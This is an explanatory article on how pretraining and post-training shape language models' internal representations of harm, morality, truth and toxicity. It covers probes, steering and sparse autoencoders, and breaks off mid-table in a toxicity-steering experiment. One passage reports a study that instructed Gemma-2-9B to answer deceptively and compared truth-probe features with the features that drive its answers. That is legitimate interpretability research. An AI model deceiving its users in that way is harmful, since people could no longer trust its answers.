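# How Training Gives Language Models Internal Representations of Harm, Honesty, Wellbeing and Other Ethical Concepts

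## How language models are trained and how concepts are read from them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track ethical concepts such as harm, moral wrongness, truth and distress. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found patterns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Such patterns form during training, without anyone writing them in by hand. Training proceeds in stages that reward quite different things.

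### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a high probability to each token in light of the ones before it. The objective, as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets it out, is a sum over the positions in a text:

J(θ) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

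Here xₜ is the token at position t and θ is the model's parameters. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes log 0.5 = −0.69 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.9 changes the contribution to −0.11, so training favours this increase. The formula has no term for whether a text is true or kind, and it gives the tokens of a threat the same weight as those of a condemnation of threats. If pretraining produces a representation of harm, it is probably because keeping track of harm helps to predict what people write next.

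The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. For example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to predict the responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the sum includes only the response's tokens. This stage therefore rewards the model for imitating the examples. If the example responses refuse to help with a burglary, the model learns to give such refusals a high probability, even if no example explains why burglary is wrong.

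Preference training works on whole responses. People, or sometimes another model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic recipe developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

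The first term is the average score r for responses y to prompts x. The second penalises the model for moving away from the starting model π_ref. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. Both methods give the model information about what to avoid, which example responses alone do not provide. Judgements about harm often enter at this stage, and they come from particular people. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that the feedback for OpenAI's InstructGPT came from about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers.

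Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores on its own outputs, so classic preference training is one form of it. A newer form replaces the learned reward model with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. A verifier V compares the model's output o with a known answer a and returns the reward r = V(o, a). This rewards correct answers to checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and code, so any effect on a model's representation of cruelty or consent would be a side effect.

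In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a complete pipeline of this kind at the Allen Institute for AI. They released the data and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can compare the model before and after a given stage.

| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 Think 7B | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Predicting the next token |
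| Midtraining and long-context training | 150 billion tokens | Predicting the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | Reproducing the example response |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 prompts, each with a response pair | Favouring the chosen response over the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | Passing a program's check, or a high mark from a judging model |

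Only about 90,000 of the fine-tuning examples, or 4%, come from safety datasets, which directly teach the model about harmful requests. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the Olmo 3 base model has already trained on some assistant-style text. Comparing it with the finished assistant therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of ordinary text and assistant training.

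### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A model processes text in a series of layers. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), the small model OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers and represents each token with 2,048 numbers, while the 7B version has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions in these two models.

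Each token starts with a vector that depends on the token and its position. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes two parts of a layer: attention, which uses the vectors of the current and all earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which uses only the current token's vector. In Türkoğlu's example, attention lets the word "river" change the vector of a later "bank".

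Each layer adds to the vector, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus all the contributions so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final state. Yu and colleagues, like many others, record the activation at the last token because it can carry information about all the text before it. A researcher can also add a vector to the sum, and later layers will process it along with everything else.

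### Directions, probes and steering

The usual way to look for a concept is to collect texts that express it (set A) and texts that do not (set B), record an activation h for each, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|A|) Σ hᵢ − (1/|B|) Σ hⱼ

with i running over A and j over B. This is the difference in means, and v is a direction: a vector along which the concept is more or less present.

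Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful texts give (4, 6) and (6, 6), with mean (5, 6). Two harmless texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). We score a text by multiplying its activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the results. The harmful texts score 7.2 and 8.4, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6. A new text at (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. This is slightly above 5.3, the midpoint between the two groups' mean scores, so the text counts as harmful.

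The meaning of such a direction depends heavily on set B. Yu and colleagues contrasted each moral foundation with the other foundations for some purposes and with breaches of social convention for others, and these contrasts identify different properties. If the harmful texts are also longer or angrier than the harmless ones, v will reflect length and anger too. The method can also miss a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

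A linear probe is a classifier that computes w · h + b and learns the weights w and the offset b from labelled activations, usually by logistic regression. Researchers usually measure its success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In the example above, the harmful text scores higher in all four pairings of a harmful text with a harmless one, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the second harmless text had scored 7.5, one pairing would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.75.

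*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) treats an AUROC of 1.000 as evidence that the model's internal state encodes the distinction unambiguously. That is fair for the texts tested, but the score doesn't show whether the model uses the distinction. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can recover a broad range of input properties even from networks with random, untrained parameters. A low score doesn't establish that the information is absent either, because a nonlinear method can sometimes recover what a linear probe misses.

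Steering tests for use. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is writing:

h' = h + αv

Positive α adds more of the concept and negative α removes some. With the unit direction from the example and α = −5, the harmful text at (6, 6) moves to (3, 2), and its score falls from 8.4 to 3.4. Steering applies this edit at every generated token without changing the parameters, so it takes much less computation than fine-tuning, as *VIAS* (2026) observes. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate direction, and researchers often keep the one that changes behaviour most, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). A successful steering result may therefore be the best of many attempts.

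Part of a model can detect a concept yet have little influence on the model's output. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on neurons, the individual units inside a model, that respond to French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The neuron in the larger model still detected French, but the model hardly depended on it.

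Probes and difference in means require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain:

z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make ĥ resemble h while keeping z sparse. The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. After training, researchers work out what each feature responds to. Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through the model for each candidate feature and had GPT-5.1 describe the passages where that feature was most active.

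One dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, about 12 million of them live. This is not a count of the model's concepts. An autoencoder can split one concept into several features, and Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond to directions, than for a strong version, in which all of them do. Days of the week are a possible exception, since some models appear to arrange them in a circle. Researchers therefore need to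 check whether each ethical concept they study corresponds to a direction.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They said it was unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

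Superposition works as long as few concepts occur together. For example, suppose three concepts are represented in two dimensions by unit directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative scores to zero recovers the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present.

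How much overlap does crowding force? For n unit directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more. Three directions in two dimensions give 0.5, as above. With 20,480 concepts in the 2,048 dimensions of OLMo-2 1B, the figure is only about 0.02. A real network need not find the best arrangement, and small overlaps add up when many concepts are active at once. Still, if the directions for two ethical concepts overlap by 0.5 in a model of this size, lack of space is a poor explanation. It is more likely that the concepts are related in the training text, or that the researcher's example texts mixed them up.

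Overlap matters for steering because adding α times one unit direction changes the score on another by α times their overlap. If the honesty direction has an overlap of 0.5 with a second direction, adding 10 times the honesty direction also raises the score on the second by 5. Later work on toxicity measures a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's.

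Finding a direction for a concept is therefore fairly easy, and it is weak evidence that the model has a dedicated representation of that concept. A dedicated representation has to track the concept even when the usual words for it are absent, be distinct from those of nearby concepts, and affect what the model writes. Lambert favours the view that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains, but thinks it holds best for light post-training and less well as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues' results fit this view. They find that the arrangement of the five moral foundations emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively changes it. But five foundations are a small part of ethics, and pretraining includes text that only depicts cruelty as well as text that labels it or explains why it is wrong. The question for each concept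 is therefore whether a dedicated representation comes from raw text, added labels, imitation, preferences or checked answers.

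## What makes a representation dedicated to one concept

Four tests help to establish whether a representation is dedicated to one concept. Each asks for more than the one before it.

1. Decoding: a probe can tell from the activations whether the concept is present.
2. Wording: the probe does better than a classifier that has only the words, and it still works on texts with new phrasing.
3. Distinctness: the concept's direction differs from those of nearby concepts.
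4. Use: changing the activation along the direction changes the model's output in the way one would expect from the concept.

### Decoding and control tasks

A representation can fail even the decoding test. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, on a copy of OLMo-2 1B whose parameters were still random. For each concern, the best of the model's 16 layers scored between 62.5% and 75%. Each score comes from only 16 test sentences, and the best of 16 layers can easily get 10 to 12 of them right by chance. A follow-up paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), reports that the mean accuracy was 0.51, or chance.

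A high score can also reflect what the probe itself has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping that tag wherever the word appears, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The model's activations cannot contain the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one was much better at memorising the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

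*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single fixed tag in the task. It argues that this makes the task a test of memorisation, quite unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe scores worse if it needs many examples or a complicated rule.

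Many ethical directions are computed as differences in means, without training a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests such directions by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of texts and recomputing the direction. The new direction is meaningless, so its score shows what the procedure alone can produce. Noël applied this test to published measurements of whether models detect that someone is testing them. Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They scored this high in part because the scoring method keeps the best layer, and because the two classes of test text differ in format, so directions unrelated to the concept can partly separate them.

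### Separating a concept from its words

A representation can pass the decoding test but fail the wording test, as probes for harmful requests show. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. On harmful requests from other datasets, the probes' accuracy fell below 45%, and in one case to zero, with the probe labelling every request harmless.

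Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these as harmful, so their accuracy was only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy rose again to at least 83%. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. The models may still represent harm, since phrasing was an easier cue for the probes to learn from the training texts.

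Minimal pairs remove many such cues. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and one or two other words decide whether it is good or bad:

| Construction | Example of the contrast | Word-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to protect / to humiliate her brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave bread to a hungry / a wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept a secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
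| Role | The judge took a gift to free an innocent / a guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

The word-only baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. Both sentences about the brother contain "she", "lied" and "brother", so their scores differ only by the weight of "protect" minus the weight of "humiliate". If the classifier trains on this pair, it can always separate the two sentences by giving "protect" the higher weight, regardless of the weight it gives "lied". Holding out individual pairs makes this harder, but the same contrast words recur in other pairs, and the classifier still reaches 0.63 overall.

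A fairer test holds out a whole construction. For example, the researcher trains on targets, consequences and roles, then tests on motives, where almost none of the contrast words appeared in training. Averaged over the four possible held-out constructions, the bag-of-words classifier scored 0.598 and a probe on the fully trained OLMo-2 1B scored 0.848. The probe scored only slightly higher, 0.858, on new pairs from constructions included in its training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral valence from context.

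That conclusion is a little too strong. A bag-of-words classifier treats "hurt" and "humiliate" as unrelated symbols, but a language model gives similar words similar vectors. A probe could therefore learn that "hurt" is an unpleasant word and transfer this to "humiliate" without taking the rest of the sentence into account. A stricter test would use sets of four sentences, such as praising someone for protecting a child, praising them for humiliating the child, and condemning them for each. Every word would appear equally often in good and bad sentences, so no weighting of single words could separate the two groups. The existing result still shows that the probe has learned more than a list of words from its training pairs.

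The wording of the texts also affects the direction. Noël used differently worded prompts to build directions for the concept of being under evaluation. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 when the wordings differed. A direction built from a single wording therefore reflects that wording as well as the concept. By Noël's more generous estimate, a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings.

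### How related concepts share a space

Care, fairness and loyalty are all moral concerns, so some overlap between their directions is reasonable. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three possible geometries. In collapse, the directions merge and the cosines between them approach 1, so the model detects moral content but does not distinguish between kinds. In isolation, the directions share almost nothing and the cosines are near 0. In integration, the directions are distinct but partly overlap, and the cosines fall between 0 and 1.

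A simple model helps to interpret the numbers. Suppose each direction combines a shared unit vector s with a private unit vector uᵢ, all at right angles to one another:

vᵢ = a·s + b·uᵢ, with a² + b² = 1

The cosine between any two directions is then a². For six moral concerns at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine was 0.26, so in this simple model about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared and the rest is specific to that concern. The actual cosines ranged from 0.19, between care and authority, to 0.33, between loyalty and authority. These directions show integration and still pass the distinctness test, but steering one concern will have side effects on the others.

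But overlap can also come from how a researcher builds the directions. Suppose two unrelated concepts have means m₁ and m₂, and the researcher subtracts the same neutral mean n from both. If the three means have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between m₁ − n and m₂ − n is 0.5, because both contain −n. For six non-moral concepts, such as sentiment, tense and topic, Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of 0.53 when all the concepts shared one set of neutral texts, and 0.013 when each had its own matched set. The moral directions also used matched texts, so this artefact does not explain their overlap.

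The measured overlap still depends on the method. For the same moral texts, the mean cosine in the first layer was 0.22 between probe weights and 0.41 between differences in means. This makes it hard to compare cosines from studies that use different methods.

Moral goodness can be decodable across wordings but insufficiently distinct from other concepts. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models conflate it with grammatical correctness and economic value. The conflation was stronger for moral content (a mean correlation of 0.48) than for emotional tone alone (0.28), and this held in 27 of 30 combinations of model and test set. This suggests that the models aren't just responding to pleasantness, even though moral sentences tend to be emotional. Tone probably explains some of the overlap, especially with economic value, where the results were more mixed. Reblitz-Richardson leaves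 open the possibility that pleasantness explains the shared part of the six moral directions.

### Decodable does not mean used

A direction can be distinct and still fail the use test. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined a direction for "this is a moral matter" in 14 models. It differed from the direction for approval or disapproval, with cosines between −0.01 and −0.47. Adding it while a model completed a phrase ending in "is a matter of" raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. But when the models judged actions, adding it lowered their evaluations of both moral and non-moral cases. The direction affects how the models classify a topic, but it doesn't specifically control moral judgement. Anyone who claims that a model uses a concept therefore has to say which behaviour the concept affects.

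A probe can find information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. A probe could still recover tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors cut the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe for harm could likewise succeed because the word vectors carry the information, even if later layers ignore it.

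One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated the process until new probes did no better than guessing. Removing part-of-speech information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing part-of-speech information in particular. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

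In at least one setting, the features a truth probe uses overlap little with those the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked its sparse autoencoder features by alignment with a truth probe, and separately by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though about two would be expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features found only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Most flips were from "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct, so removing the shared features changed the answers without making them more honest.

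Part of the problem is that researchers often steer with the wrong direction. The best probe divides the difference between two groups' means by the variance within each group, because a difference is harder to detect when individual texts vary more. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 on one axis, with a variance of 4, and by 1 on another, with a variance of 0.25. The probe's weights are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.25 = 4, so it relies mostly on the second axis even though most of the difference lies on the first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared such directions in three models while holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

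*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) partly addresses this problem by restricting the probe to directions that strongly affect later layers. Across 50 concepts, the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So some concepts that seem unused are probably usable with a better choice of direction.

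A successful steering experiment needs controls too, because any large change to the activations can alter the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a direction for correct answers, on 617 questions about common misconceptions. The error rate was 61% at one end of the steering range and 52% at the other. Steering along random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The effect is modest, but it depends on the direction, as the use test requires.

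When steering fails, the result is harder to interpret. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (r = −0.002) between a probe's confidence that a medical answer was wrong and the effect of steering on that answer. But erasing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and 88% of the signal was shared with other computations for the task. The model was using the information, but in a form that did not allow one fixed vector to correct its answers.

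### Measuring change after accuracy stops rising

Researchers can run these tests on successive checkpoints to find out which part of training produces a representation, but probe accuracy soon stops being informative. On OLMo-2 1B, a probe for pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there through step 36,000, the last early checkpoint that Reblitz-Richardson tested. The task is easy, since even a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.86. Accuracy also measures only which side of the boundary each text is on, so it doesn't change when a text moves from just inside the boundary to far inside.

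Critical noise measures how much room is left. The researcher adds random noise to the activations and finds the level at which the probe stops working:

σ* = min { σ ∈ S : A(f, h + ε) < 0.6 },  ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

f is the trained probe for one layer, A is its accuracy, and ε is the noise, drawn independently for each entry of the activation h. The set S contains the noise levels to try, initially 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. If every text is on the correct side of the boundary at distance m, the accuracy under noise is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about 3.9m. Doubling m doubles the noise that the probe tolerates, but its accuracy without noise stays at 100%.

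The measure has limits at both ends. If the probe scores below 0.6 without noise, its critical noise is 0.1 by construction. If its score never falls below 0.6 at any noise level, its critical noise is the largest level in S, which Reblitz-Richardson later raised to 100.

A more serious problem is that deeper layers have larger activations. In OLMo-2 1B, their root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared entry) grows about eightfold, from 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. Multiplying every activation in a layer by 8 also multiplies every distance from the boundary and the critical noise by 8, but doesn't change the information the activations carry. Late layers will therefore look more robust even if they represent the concept no better.

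The correction is to divide each layer's activations by their root-mean-square size, retrain the probe and add noise on the new scale. At step 36,000, late layers had 7.1 times the critical noise of early ones without the correction, but with it the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training. The average critical noise over all layers fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 without the correction, but rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 with it. Most of the apparent change after accuracy levelled off therefore came from a change in the scale of the activations.

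Reblitz-Richardson recommends corrected values for comparisons between layers and raw values within a layer. Corrected values also seem safer for comparing different checkpoints or models, even at the same layer. In one comparison of three fine-tuned copies of the same model, activation sizes differed by about 10% on average, and correcting for this removed about two-thirds of the gap in critical noise. The correction is incomplete because it equalises only the overall size of the activations. A layer whose activations vary mainly along a few directions can still respond differently to noise that is equal in all directions.

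## Toxicity and how often it appears in the pretraining text

The clearest controlled experiments on how pretraining data affects an ethical concept involve toxicity, because researchers can add toxic documents to a corpus or remove them and retrain the model. They usually define toxicity using the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people labelled as profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. Toxicity in this sense depends partly on vocabulary and tone, and the classifier gives some neutral text a high score.

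### What toxicity filters remove

Developers often filter toxic documents out of the pretraining text so that the model writes less toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how this filtering affects a model's ability to recognise toxic text as well as its tendency to write it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, each with a different toxicity cut-off. They tested recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and toxic output by having each model continue a set of prompts without any fine-tuning. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of C4.

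| Documents removed | Text left | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, and fine-tuning on the recognition task did not close the gap. Most of this decline was on DynaHate, a set of hateful messages that people wrote to fool a classifier. AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.756 on DynaHate's hardest round, but only from 0.911 to 0.902 on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. The model trained without the least toxic documents was the best at recognising toxicity.

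The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, but having less text to learn from is probably not the main reason the model recognised toxicity less well. When a filter for text quality removed 54% of C4, recognition improved by 1.8%. Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, another pretraining collection. Removing the books, its most toxic part, cut the text by 7% and recognition by 1.3%, while removing biomedical articles cut the text by 15% but recognition by only 0.2%.

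These are all tests of behaviour. A model might recognise toxicity less well because its activations carry less information about it, or because they carry the same information in a form that is harder to use.

### Entanglement in a toy model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest a mechanism. If a corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may end up close to the directions for unrelated but more common concepts. Steering against toxicity would then disturb those concepts too. They call this closeness entanglement, and for a concept i they define it as

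Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i

where each v is a unit direction. Suppose three directions in a plane point at 0, 10 and 95 degrees. The first two overlap by cos 10° = 0.98, so each has an entanglement of 0.98. The third overlaps with its nearest neighbours by only 0.09, so a researcher could steer along it and barely affect the others. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions are just as hard to change separately. If the direction for politeness were exactly opposite to the one for rudeness, adding politeness would always remove rudeness.

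A concept's entanglement score depends on which other concepts it is compared with. Toxicity might score 0.1 against geography, tense and topic, but 0.7 once profanity is added. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this problem by using synthetic data, where all the features are known, and averaging the same quantity over them. A low score isn't always desirable. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) proposes that some overlaps reflect real relations in meaning, and that forcing the directions apart would distort the concepts. Toxicity and anger plausibly overlap in this way.

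Li and colleagues first studied entanglement in a toy language model with four layers and four numbers per activation. Its training text came from three cyclic chains over the same four symbols. One chain might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D. To predict what follows A, the model has to identify which chain the text follows. Each chain yields four distinct sequences, and each of the 12 sequences counts as one feature. With 12 feature directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more.

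They then made one chain rarer than the other two, by varying amounts, and trained ten models on each version of the data. Features from the common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare chain were more entangled when the chain was rarest, but their entanglement fell sharply to nearly the same level as the chain's share of the data grew. Entanglement cannot exceed 1, so the drop is at most about 0.2. The experiment also shows only that a rare feature becomes about as distinct as common ones as its data increase, and gives no reason to expect that even more data would make it unusually distinct.

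The toy model is also far more crowded than a real one, where lack of space causes very little overlap between concepts. A rare concept in a wide model is therefore less likely to be forced to share a direction.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained small autoencoders on real text, with words as the features, and found that the overlap between features depends on which words occur together as well as on frequency. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words kept overlaps that reflect these correlations, and the network had to filter out interference for 4,073 others. As the networks grew wider, the directions for the names of the months reached right angles sooner than those for the Roman numerals. So common features do not always have the least overlap. For toxicity, this means that the words appearing near toxic words in a corpus could affect the direction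 of the toxic words as much as their frequency does.

### Adding 4chan to a nearly clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They started with C4, a corpus nearly free of toxic text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which they treat as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They did two training runs at each step.

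They then looked for toxicity inside the attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each of 8,960 Toxigen texts, and trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the texts, for a total of 384 probes per model (24 layers of 16 heads). On the remaining texts, the probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the model with none (p = 0.0002, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This comparison did not include the models with intermediate shares of 4chan.

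The average gain in accuracy was small, but the distribution of accuracies had a fatter right tail, meaning that more heads were especially good at separating toxic from harmless text. Steering needs only a few good heads, so the practical effect could still be large.

The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Heads in the same model process the same texts and build on one another's outputs, so they are not 384 independent observations. A second pair of training runs could easily differ from the first by a fraction of a point. Li and colleagues also give no word-only baseline, though it is hard to do well on Toxigen by spotting slurs, since most of its toxic statements are subtle.

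The gain is small because probes can detect toxicity almost as well in the representations of the model trained on C4 alone. This suggests that heavy exposure to toxic text sharpened a distinction the model could already make. The model may have learned that distinction from the toxic text that remains in C4, or from news, fiction and arguments about abuse.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream with a separate set of toxic comments, took the most accurate layer, and listed the 50 tokens closest to the probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the model trained with 25% 4chan data, whose list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock". But both lists also contain names of groups, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second, so the directions seem to track partly who receives abuse rather than abuse itself. A test for distinctness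 should catch this kind of mixing, which adding more 4chan text did not remove.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

If the 4chan models represent toxicity better, it should be easier to steer them away from it. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of 30 attention heads at three different strengths. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The Perspective API rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

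Damage to general ability was measured by the loss on ordinary web text. This loss is the average negative log probability the model gives the correct token, which pretraining minimizes, so lower is better. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a typical probability of 7.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.88 to 5.6%.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Loss | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
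| C4 only | None | 2.60 | 41.4 | 31.2 |
| C4 only | Weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| C4 only | Medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| C4 only | Strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 2.62 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 2.65 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 2.85 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
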